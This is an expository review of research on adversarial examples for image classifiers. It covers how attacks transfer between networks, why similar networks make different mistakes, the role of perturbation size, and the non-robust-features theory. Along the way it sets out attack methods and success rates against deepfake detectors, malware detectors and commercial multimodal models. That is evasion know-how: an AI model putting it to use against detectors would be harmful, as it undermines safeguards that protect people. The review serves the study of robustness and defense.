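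Liu and colleagues also compared gradient directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine was close to 0 for every pair of different networks, including the pairs of ResNets. If networks trained on the same task came to resemble one linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, their gradients would point in similar directions. The result therefore counts against that suggestion, at least for ImageNet.

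Attacks can transfer between networks with nearly perpendicular gradients, partly because an attack doesn't need to follow a network's gradient closely to fool it. Suppose a network's loss rises linearly, and moving a fraction α of the permitted distance along its gradient is enough to cross the boundary. Moving the full permitted distance in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α will then also cross it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² such directions can be perpendicular to one another, which is 25 directions when α = 0.2.

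They searched for such directions on MNIST with an ℓ2 limit of 5. For a fully connected source network, they found an average of 44 per image, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a convolutional source network, they found an average of 15, of which 2 also fooled a second convolutional network. Each pair of networks therefore shared some weaknesses but not all, and the convolutional pair shared far fewer.

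A cosine close to 0 can also be well above chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 is nearly twenty times that, and might be enough for an adversarial example to transfer when the perturbation limit is large.

More recent evidence agrees, but it is limited. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models based on the fly's visual system, included six ordinary convolutional networks for comparison. Networks of the same size trained from different seeds had gradients with an average cosine of −0.08, but half of the attacks transferred between them at a fixed perturbation limit. That rate comes from only 24 trials.

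Whether attacks transfer between two networks can depend more on the networks' robustness than on their architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, call the idea that shared architecture explains transfer "highly conditional", because attacks transfer weakly between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Robust networks with different architectures can share more weaknesses than that pair. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those computed on standard ones, both within and across architectures. The effect was strongest when the target model was also adversarially trained. Both results concern whether the target model errs, not which wrong class it gives.

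Models trained on the same data do not necessarily share weaknesses either. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. At first, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in the threes and matching signs in the sevens. The quadratic classifier could separate the digits perfectly using the product of the two pixels, which the linear classifier could not use. Both remained easy to fool, but the attack that worked on one no longer worked on the other. Because the researchers added this pattern deliberately, the experiment proves that such a case is possible but does not show that real datasets contain one.

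### Fooling some networks and sparing others

Instead of watching where ordinary attacks end up, one can search directly for images that separate similar networks. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, trained five convolutional networks on MNIST with the same architecture, data and training procedure. Only the random initial weights differed. With full access to four of the networks, they looked for a perturbation that would make each one give a particular answer. For network i, let pᵢ(x) be its list of class probabilities and tᵢ a list with 1 for the desired class and 0 elsewhere. One version of the attack adjusts the image to reduce

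J(x) = Σᵢ ‖pᵢ(x) − tᵢ‖²

The sum is small only if every network outputs its assigned class. The assigned class can be correct for some networks and wrong for others.

Khan and colleagues tested all 15 non-empty groups that can be formed from four networks. For each group, they tried to make its members classify a zero as a nine while the remaining networks still classified it as a zero. Both of their search methods succeeded for every group on all 25 test images. They then tried to make each network in a group predict its own randomly chosen wrong class while the remaining networks still classified the image correctly. One of the methods, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, again succeeded for every group.

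The second result is more relevant to different mistakes. It means that an attacker can find points near an image of a zero where four almost identically trained networks give almost any combination of answers the attacker wants. The paper concludes that such networks do not "think alike" at all, which goes further than its evidence. An attack designed to find disagreement can show that disagreement is possible, but an ordinary attack on one network may rarely produce it. The experiment also used a single digit from a simple dataset, though the paper reports similar results for other digits.

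On average, fooling more than one of the four networks took a smaller perturbation than fooling only one, which hints that the networks have much in common. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their search methods did not find the smallest possible perturbations. Another possible reason is that the networks' decision boundaries lie close together. An attacker could then cross all of them by moving a little farther in a shared direction, but crossing only one would require finding an unusual spot where that boundary separates from the rest.

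### Architecture, pretraining or data

Most of these experiments involve only a few networks, so it is hard to say which kind of similarity matters most. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested this with 60 networks that classify pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. The networks covered every combination of six backbones (the main body of the network), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Half were pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs and half to recognise faces. Four of the training sets each contained a different type of manipulation, and the fifth contained all four types.

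Mamede and colleagues attacked 2,000 manipulated images on each detector, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59 detectors. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, and CW-EOT, a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that searches for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise. To isolate the effect of each kind of similarity, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other relevant respects. The table gives the increase in the transfer rate, in percentage points, when the source and target detectors shared a given property.

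| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every kind of similarity between detectors increased transfer, but which kind mattered most depended on the attack. For AutoAttack, the exact backbone mattered most. For CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both mattered more than the backbone. Belonging to the same broad family added little for either attack. The increases are large relative to the average transfer rates of 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives two detectors similar boundaries close to an image, while shared data lead them to rely on similar patterns. They did not measure gradients or internal activity, so this remains a hypothesis.

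The only error a detector of this kind can make on a manipulated picture is to call it authentic. Two fooled detectors therefore always make the same mistake, so the study cannot show which similarities would make different mistakes less likely when there are ten or a thousand classes. It also includes only one training run per combination, so the effect of changing only the seed is unknown. Evidence from malware detection suggests that the seed would have some effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks computed on a model trained from a different seed still worked on the target model, but less often.

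## What a larger perturbation changes and what it does not

When two similar networks give different wrong answers to the same image, the perturbation may have been too small. An image that has only just left the "cat" region can lie close to several other boundaries, so a slight difference between the networks decides which wrong class each one predicts. A larger perturbation towards "dog" might lead both to the same answer. Waseda and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by repeating their attacks with gradually larger values of ε.

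### The perturbation-size experiment

Waseda and colleagues attacked two source models, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with non-targeted and targeted versions of FGM and ten-step PGD. As the perturbation size ε grew, the attacks fooled the target models more often, and the source and target models made the same mistake more often. The proportion of images on which they gave different wrong classes stayed nearly constant or rose.

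Waseda and colleagues write in their abstract that similar models make different mistakes "regardless of the perturbation size". On their conference poster, they write that this happens "even between very similar models or with large perturbations". The "or" fits the evidence better, because one experiment varied model similarity at a single ε for each dataset, and another varied ε for two source models on CIFAR-10. The finding also cannot hold at every perturbation size. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a real photograph of a dog, and any two accurate models would label it a dog.

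The disagreement share, however, fell as ε grew wherever the different-mistake ratio stayed constant, so by this measure the models agreed more. In the targeted PGD attack on ResNet-18 described earlier, for example, the share would fall from 37% to 23% if the number of same mistakes doubled and the number of different mistakes stayed unchanged. Where the different-mistake ratio rose, the share still fell if same mistakes grew by a larger proportion.

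PGD's step length in the experiment was a fixed fraction of ε, so a larger ε also meant coarser steps. One-step attacks often transfer better than basic iterative ones, so the coarser steps may explain part of the rise in same mistakes. This problem doesn't arise with FGM, which takes a single step in the same direction whatever the value of ε.

### Which images count at each size

Both measures of disagreement include only examples that fooled the source model, and a larger ε adds new ones. Suppose an attack on 2,000 images fools the source model on 400 of them at a small ε and 1,600 at a larger one, and that 10% are different mistakes in both cases. That gives 40 different mistakes at the small ε and 160 at the larger one. All 160 could come from the 1,200 new images, while the original 40 have become same mistakes. The ratio would then stay at 10% even though the larger perturbation had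 resolved every original disagreement.

How fast the set of images that fool a network grows depends on the size of ε. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues measured how much accuracy various networks lost under attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017). For small ε, the loss followed a power law, A · εᴮ. The exponent B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for the fast gradient sign method, its ℓ2 version and PGD. With an exponent of 1, doubling ε doubles the number of images that fool the network, so half of the images that fool it at the larger ε are new. For a one-step attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely, the exponent was between 1.8 and 2.5, so doubling ε multiplies the number of images that fool the network by 3.5 to 5.7.

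Cubuk and colleagues trace the power law to the gap between a network's two highest logits. Many images have a small gap, and small gaps of different sizes are about equally common. An attack that can close a gap twice as large therefore changes the answer on about twice as many images. At larger ε the curve flattens because the attack already fools the network on most of the images it can affect.

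Changes in the set of images are therefore a serious concern at small ε, but less so when the attack nearly always fools the source model. The targeted PGD attack at ε = 1.0 already fooled ResNet-18 on 92% of the images, so a larger perturbation could increase the number of such images by at most 9%. One-step attacks fool the source model less reliably, so their results at different perturbation sizes are harder to compare. Researchers can avoid this problem by following the images that fool the source model at the smallest ε as ε increases, and leaving out any that stop fooling it.

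Following individual images would also show changes that cancel out in the totals. As ε grows, an image may go from unfooled to a different mistake, and later to the same mistake. If about as many images enter the different-mistake category as leave it, the different-mistake ratio stays roughly constant even though no image stays in that category.

### Start values and slopes

A simple linear model shows why some disagreements could last and others not. Suppose an attacker moves an image x a distance ε along a fixed direction v of length one. To a first approximation, the score of each class j changes at a constant rate:

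sⱼ(x + εv) ≈ aⱼ + ε · bⱼ

The start value aⱼ is the score of class j for the unaltered image. The slope bⱼ = ∇ₓsⱼ(x) · v is the rate at which that score rises along v. The attacker computes v on the source model, but every model has its own start values and its own slopes along v.

Cubuk and colleagues use the same approximation to predict when an attacked network will change its answer. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the start value and slope of the correct class, wrong class j overtakes it at

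εⱼ = (a₀ − aⱼ) / (bⱼ − b₀)

provided that bⱼ is larger than b₀. The network first makes a mistake at the smallest of these values. The following invented scores show what can happen after that. Model A is the source model, and B and C are two possible target models.

| | Cat (correct) | Dog | Frog | Answer at ε = 0.5 | Answer at ε = 1 | Answer at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 − 4ε | 1 + 3ε | 1 + 2ε | cat | dog | dog |
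| Model B | 5 − 4ε | 1 + 2ε | 1 + 3ε | cat | frog | frog |
| Model C | 5 − 4ε | 1 + 3ε | 3 + 2ε | frog | frog | dog |

At ε = 4/7, or about 0.57, "dog" overtakes "cat" in model A and "frog" overtakes "cat" in model B. The two models disagree at every larger ε, and the disagreement grows because "dog" leads "frog" by ε in A and trails it by ε in B.

Model C has the same slopes as A but starts with a higher score for "frog". Its prediction switches from "cat" to "frog" at ε = 0.33 and from "frog" to "dog" at ε = 2. Models A and C therefore make different mistakes when ε is between 0.57 and 2, and the same mistake above 2.

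The general rule follows from the difference between the scores of two wrong classes j and k:

(aⱼ − aₖ) + ε · (bⱼ − bₖ)

Each class's start value is fixed, while the contribution from its slope grows with ε. At a large enough ε, the model predicts the class with the steepest slope, whatever the start values. Two models then agree if the same class has the steepest slope in both. A larger perturbation makes differences in start values matter less, but it doesn't change the order of the slopes.

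Two models can make different mistakes even if their slopes are nearly the same. Suppose model A has slopes of 3.0 for "dog" and 2.9 for "frog", and model B has 2.9 and 3.0. Each slope differs by only about 3%, yet the models make different mistakes at every perturbation size that fools them both. Two networks trained from the same initial weights could easily differ by that much if the training images came in a different order. This would explain how very similar networks can keep making different mistakes, though only on images where two wrong classes have nearly equal slopes.

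The class scores of real networks change only roughly linearly as a perturbation grows. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten class scores of one maxout network as they moved a single image, a handwritten four, along the direction of the fast gradient sign method. The scores formed straight segments joined at corners, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. The slopes change at a corner, however, so the order of two wrong classes can reverse more than once. On the whole MNIST test set, Cubuk and colleagues found that the linear formula accurately predicted the perturbation needed to fool a network when that perturbation was small, and became less accurate as it grew.

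Iterative attacks fit the model even less well, because PGD recomputes its direction at each step and may follow a different path at each ε. Once a non-targeted attack has changed the source model's answer from "cat" to "dog", further steps along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss mainly lower the "cat" score and raise the "dog" score, which strengthens the mistake. If the target model responds to the same patterns, these steps also raise its "dog" score, which could help explain why same mistakes become more common as ε grows.

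### A large change for one model may be small for another

Start values strongly influence which mistake a model makes at small ε. Cubuk and colleagues report that in more than 95% of successful attacks with the fast gradient sign method at limits below 50/255, the first class to overtake the correct one was the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score for the unaltered image. Two models with different runners-up are therefore likely to make different mistakes just past the boundary.

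The runner-up class may keep influencing the target model's answer at larger perturbations than it does in the source model. The attacker chose the direction v to follow the source model's gradient, which may be nearly perpendicular to the target model's. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.1, moving the input a distance ε along v raises the target model's loss only as much as moving it ε/10 along the target model's own gradient, as long as the loss is roughly linear. A perturbation that moves the input far past the source model's decision boundary may therefore leave it close to the target model's boundary, where the target model's runner-up class still determines the answer.

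*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compared attacks on several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in 2016, including two copies of Inception v3 with different initial weights and training orders. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the basic iterative attack transferred between the two copies in 41% to 46% of cases, judged by whether the target model's top answer was wrong. When an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct class out of a model's top five answers, only 15% to 16% of the examples that succeeded on the source model also succeeded on the target model. Even at this size, which is large by the usual standards, the correct class usually stayed in the target model's top five.

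Disagreement at the sizes researchers normally test could therefore arise because the slopes favour different classes, in which case no increase in ε would remove it, or because the perturbation is still too small for the target model. In the invented example, A and C stop disagreeing only at ε = 2, three and a half times the perturbation needed to fool A, so an experimenter who stopped at ε = 1.5 could not tell C from B.

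### How transfer grows with size

The two Inception networks also provide a check on the problem of changing images. For every attack tested, the transfer rate rose with ε. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source network grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. Nearly all of the target's additional errors must therefore have been on images that had already fooled the source at the smaller size. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* did not record whether the two networks gave the same wrong class.

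In later experiments, transfer also usually grew with ε. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found this across 18 ImageNet classifiers, and found that non-targeted attacks transferred far more often than targeted ones. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacked commercial models that accept images, and reports an average success rate of 4.0% at ε = 4/255 and 80.0% at ε = 32/255.

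The increase is especially clear on CIFAR-10. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) gives the following rates for non-targeted attacks computed on ordinarily trained source networks.

| Target model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.2% | 62.9% | 83.2% |
| VGG-16 | 30.1% | 54.5% | 81.0% |
| Inception v3 | 41.7% | 64.8% | 84.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.6% | 80.5% | 91.0% |

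These are ℓ∞ limits, whereas Waseda and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.9, close to the ε = 1.0 of their main experiments. Changing every value by 16/255 gives a distance of about 3.5.

At such a large size, few examples fail to fool the target model, so same mistakes can increase much further only by replacing different mistakes. The two measures of disagreement also nearly coincide. If 91% of the examples fool the target model, a different-mistake ratio of 10% corresponds to a disagreement share of 11%, compared with 24% if only 41% of the examples fool it. Sizes at which almost every example transfers therefore offer the clearest test of whether a larger perturbation makes two networks agree.

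One study seems to contradict the general pattern. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) applied seven attacks to seven networks on four sets of medical images, including skin lesions and chest X-rays. When they raised the ℓ∞ limit sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, transfer stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% among convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% among vision transformers. They conclude that the size of a perturbation has little to do with its success.

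A simpler possible explanation is a flaw in the study's design. Curl and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. They counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report how often the networks were wrong before it. Three of the datasets have five, seven and nine classes, so a network guessing at random would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time without any attack. On the chest X-rays, the reported success rate against vision transformers was 100% for both direct and transfer attacks. Success rates would vary just as little with perturbation size if the networks had misclassified most of the original images, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of perturbation size.

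### Damage to the image or a shared weakness

When an adversarial example transfers at a large ε, the perturbation may exploit a weakness that both models share, or it may damage the image so much that many models would fail on it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang and colleagues argue that the usual test, a non-targeted attack at 16/255, cannot distinguish between the two. They therefore used 4/255 as the main size for their non-targeted tests. They also ran targeted attacks, reasoning that general damage is unlikely to lead a model to one particular wrong class.

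Their main comparison used 500 ImageNet-style images that every model classified correctly. The source model was a standard ResNet-50, and the targets were three standard networks with quite different designs: ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The table gives the average transfer to these three targets for plain ten-step PGD and for OPS, the strongest of the seven attacks tested. OPS transforms the input image to make its perturbations transfer better.

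| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, non-targeted | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS, non-targeted | 14.3% | 71.9% |
| OPS, targeted | 0.3% | 11.7% |

Non-targeted PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every image at both sizes, so a change in the set of images cannot explain the increase from 2.8% to 6.2%. The other five attacks had non-targeted rates of 5.5% to 8.6% at 4/255 and 17.1% to 51.4% at 16/255. Their targeted rates never exceeded 1.6%. Some of those targeted failures are weak evidence about transfer, because the attack often failed on the source model too. One method made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class on only 13.6% of images at 16/255.

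The targeted results for PGD and OPS are more informative. PGD made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class on 99.4% of the images at both 4/255 and 16/255, but none of the target models ever predicted it. If one of those images fooled a target model, it therefore caused a different mistake at either size. OPS made ResNet-50 predict the chosen class on 95.0% of the images at 4/255 and on all of them at 16/255, so its targeted transfer rate is close to the same-mistake ratio. That rate rose from about 0.3% to 11.7%. Whether a larger perturbation causes the same mistake more often therefore depends heavily on the attack. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the targeted images led to other wrong classes, so the different-mistake ratio is unknown.

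The same figures limit how much of the transfer we can attribute to damage. PGD and OPS were both limited to 16/255, but non-targeted PGD caused errors on only 6.2% of the images, so a change of that size is not enough by itself to make most models fail. The choice of source model mattered even more than the choice of attack. PGD examples that Wang and colleagues computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B, again at 16/255, fooled the four standard networks on an average of 78.5% of the images.

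A perturbation could still do unusual damage by altering the parts of the image that every model relies on. The pattern of mistakes would help to distinguish this from a shared weakness. If an attack only weakens the evidence for the correct class, models that rank different classes second should make different mistakes. If it adds patterns of a particular wrong class that both models recognise, they should make the same mistake more often. So an increase in the different-mistake ratio at large ε could come partly from damage. Lookalike classes complicate the test, because they often lead two models to rank the same class second.

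Wang and colleagues measured the weak transfer mentioned earlier, between a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at a perturbation size of 4/255. Plain PGD computed on the standard network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of the images, and PGD computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. None of the seven attacks exceeded 2.2% in the first direction or 6.4% in the second.

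That second figure is hard to interpret because ε is small. PGD fooled the adversarially trained network itself on only 32.2% of the images, so most of the perturbations computed on it did not cross even its own decision boundary. Transfer might be stronger with a larger limit. At 16/255, the examples computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the standard Swin-B on 95.6% of the images. Swin-B is a different architecture from ResNet-50, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the weak transfer at 4/255 may not persist at larger sizes.

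Adversarially trained networks also show how much transfer rates can depend on how often the attack succeeds on the source network. Between four such networks of different architectures, average PGD transfer rose from 5.8% at 4/255 to 37.2% at 16/255, while PGD's average success on the source network rose from 30.2% to 84.7%. Dividing the transfer rate by the success rate on the source network gives about 19% at the smaller size and 44% at the larger. With this rough correction, transfer slightly more than doubled, whereas the uncorrected rate rose about sixfold.

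## The first explanation: networks weigh non-robust features differently

In the linear approximation, two networks keep disagreeing at large perturbation sizes when the score for "dog" rises fastest in one and the score for "frog" rises fastest in the other. The approximation does not explain why the same perturbation favours different classes in similar networks. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can contain faint patterns of several classes, and that networks weigh these patterns differently. The idea of such patterns comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are easy to fool partly because they rely on patterns that predict the class in real images but mean nothing to people.

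### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and give their definitions for two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

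E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E means the average over real images. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still points to the correct class on average after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition even for γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

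Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for cats (y = +1) and −0.3 for dogs (y = −1), which makes its usefulness 0.3. If an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.2 and it is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2 and it is non-robust. The same feature can therefore be robust at a small ε and non-robust at a larger one, so a larger ε gives an attacker more features to exploit.

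Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model in which a linear classifier takes features as its inputs. A faint texture that predicts "dog" as well as a tail does can get as much weight as the tail, even though a small perturbation can reverse the texture but not the tail.

### Learning real classes from wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it on its own training images. For each image they picked a class t, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and labelled the altered image t. A picture that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

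If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real dogs. On CIFAR-10, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues chose t at random and 43.7% when they relabelled each class as the next one on the list. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% for random labels and 64.4% for fixed ones. CIFAR-10 is the clearer test because dog breeds make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that set, so a network that always predicted "dog" might also score well there.

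The result for fixed labels is stronger evidence than the result for random ones, although the accuracy is lower. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" include as many dogs as cats, so the feature averages 0 among them before the attack. Afterwards it averages 0.1 among the images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A new network can learn this weak correlation and then use it on real images, where the signal is ten times as strong. It can't do this with fixed labels, because all the images that share a new label come from the same original class, and their robust features still strongly indicate that class.

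A control experiment gives some idea of how much this leakage of robust features can contribute. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure but attacked an adversarially trained network, which should leave few predictive non-robust features in the perturbations. The new network's accuracy was 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed ones, so leakage can probably lift accuracy well above 10% when the labels are random.

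Other groups have found the same effect, though its size varies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, also used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and obtained 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with fixed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the effect but argue that the theory overlooks adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tried random labels on five medical image datasets, and the new networks scored well above chance on all of them. On one dataset the new network reached 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%.

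It is less clear what the patterns look like. Springer and colleagues distinguish accidental regularities in a dataset from small fragments of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They took networks that should have learned only non-robust features, because they were trained on relabelled images, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network that relied entirely on accidental regularities should fail this test. With fixed labels, accuracy was 22% to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance level, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. Some non-robust features therefore seem to be fragments of things people recognise, although the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

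### Why two networks would make the same mistake

If an altered picture of a cat contains patterns that predict "dog" in real photographs, another network trained on real photographs has probably learned some of those patterns, so it will tend to answer "dog" too. The theory therefore predicts that the networks will make the same mistake, while the geometric account of nearby boundaries predicts only that both will err.

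Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on the fixed-label images they had made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The pattern also appeared when they counted only cases where the target model predicted the attacker's chosen class. If the attack succeeds on the source model, nearly all of these are cases where both models make the same mistake. The result suggests that architectures differ in how readily they learn a given set of non-robust features, though five architectures are few and some may simply learn better from any data.

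Waseda and colleagues extend the theory to different mistakes with an argument that has two premises:

- One altered image can contain non-robust features of two wrong classes, such as "dog" and "frog".
- Two networks can give those features different weights.

If both hold, one network can classify an image as "dog" and the other can classify the same image as "frog". The argument would also explain why larger perturbations do not reduce the different-mistake ratio, because they strengthen the patterns in the image but do not change the networks' weights.

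### A worked example with two classes

Waseda and colleagues show in their supplement how much the weights can matter, using a simple calculation. It has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d = 1,000 weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. For η ≈ 0.11, a single feature has the correct sign only about 54% of the time, but a weighted sum of all 1,000 can be very reliable.

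Classifier A gives the features the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. Classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. For either classifier, the average score in favour of the correct class, divided by the standard deviation of the score, is

η · [d(d + 1)/2] / √( d(d + 1)(2d + 1)/6 ) ≈ 3

A normally distributed score whose average is three standard deviations above zero is positive about 99.9% of the time. Both classifiers are therefore right on about 99.9% of unaltered inputs, and they would be hard to distinguish using ordinary test data.

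Now an attacker shifts each of the first 500 features by 2η against the correct class, so that its average becomes −ηy. These features carry a quarter of A's total weight and three quarters of B's. The average scores, in standard deviations, become

A: (3/4 − 1/4) × 3 = 1.5

B: (1/4 − 3/4) × 3 = −1.5

After the same change to the input, classifier A is still right about 93% of the time, while B is right only about 7% of the time.

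This attack is artificial because it stops exactly halfway through the list. An ordinary gradient attack on B would shift every feature in proportion to B's weight on it. The cosine between the two lists of weights is about 0.5, so A's score would fall about half as fast as B's. At an ℓ2 size of 4.5, B would be right 7% of the time and A 77%. At a size of 9, A would also be right only 7% of the time. The classifiers would still differ, but a larger perturbation would remove most of the difference.

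With only two classes, there is only one possible wrong answer, so the example can explain why one network is fooled and another is not, but not why two fooled networks make different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues state that the analysis extends to several classes but do not work it out. To sketch the extension, suppose all 1,000 features indicate "cat", and an attacker changes the first 500 to values typical of dogs and the last 500 to values typical of frogs. Classifier A, which has three quarters of its weight on the second half, would usually answer "frog", while classifier B would usually answer "dog". Strengthening both sets of patterns equally would widen the lead of "frog" in A and of "dog" in B, so a larger perturbation of this kind would not end the disagreement.

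The sketch depends on an input that contains patterns of two wrong classes. Waseda and colleagues set out to show that real images can be altered to contain both.

### Making two networks disagree on purpose

Their method, which they call the N-targeted attack, gives each network its own chosen class. For two networks with losses L₁ and L₂ and chosen classes t₁ and t₂, it looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

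L₁(x′, t₁) + L₂(x′, t₂), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

The search works like PGD, except that each step follows the sum of the two networks' gradients. It closely resembles the attack Khan and colleagues used to separate networks on MNIST. Waseda and colleagues ran 100 steps per image, with ε = 2.0 for Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10, and chose both classes at random for each image.

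On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, both networks predicted the classes chosen for them on 92% to 99% of the images, even when they had the same architecture and initial weights. Fashion-MNIST was harder, with success rates of 93% for two small convolutional networks with the same initial weights, 60% for a convolutional and a fully connected network, and 46% for two fully connected networks with the same initial weights.

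We can't tell from an attack's success alone whether it used patterns that also occur in real images, so Waseda and colleagues applied the relabelling test twice to each set of altered images. They labelled every image with the first network's predicted class, trained new networks on the set and tested them on real images. They then repeated this with the second network's predicted class. If new networks can learn the real classes from each set of labels, the altered images must contain useful patterns of both predicted classes.

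The table lists the supplement's test accuracies for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where guessing is right 10% of the time. Paired networks of the same architecture also had the same initial weights. The VGG-16 networks trained on the relabelled images generally used batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity inside the network.

| Dataset and attacked pair | First labels, new ResNet-18 | First labels, new VGG-16 | Second labels, new ResNet-18 | Second labels, new VGG-16 |
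|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, VGG-16 | 51.3% | 53.9% | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10: two ResNet-18s | 50.1% | 54.1% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10: two VGG-16s | 63.5% | 68.8% | 11.0% | 73.1% |
| STL-10: ResNet-18, VGG-16 | 24.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| STL-10: two ResNet-18s | 18.6% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| STL-10: two VGG-16s | 38.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, all twelve accuracies were between 62% and 83%. Most of the results therefore support the claim that one altered image can contain useful patterns of two wrong classes.

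There were two exceptions on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 learned almost nothing from two of the sets labelled with a VGG-16's chosen class, reaching 10.2% and 11.0% accuracy. With 10,000 test images, 10.2% is indistinguishable from guessing, although the paper describes all its accuracies as above chance. The images clearly contained useful patterns, because a new VGG-16 trained on the same two sets reached 71.0% and 73.1%, its best results on CIFAR-10.

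ResNet-18 probably does pick up the features that VGG-16 uses, so these failures are weak support for the theory. When Waseda and colleagues attacked two VGG-16s with the same initial weights, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with the first network's labels and 11.0% with the second's, even though the images were the same and the two attacked networks differed only through chance events in training. ResNet-18 also reached 53.7% with a VGG-16's labels on STL-10. Unstable training on mislabelled images is a more likely cause of the failures, although Waseda and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and levels of data augmentation to find good settings. Repeated runs would help to settle this, but they give only one accuracy for each combination.

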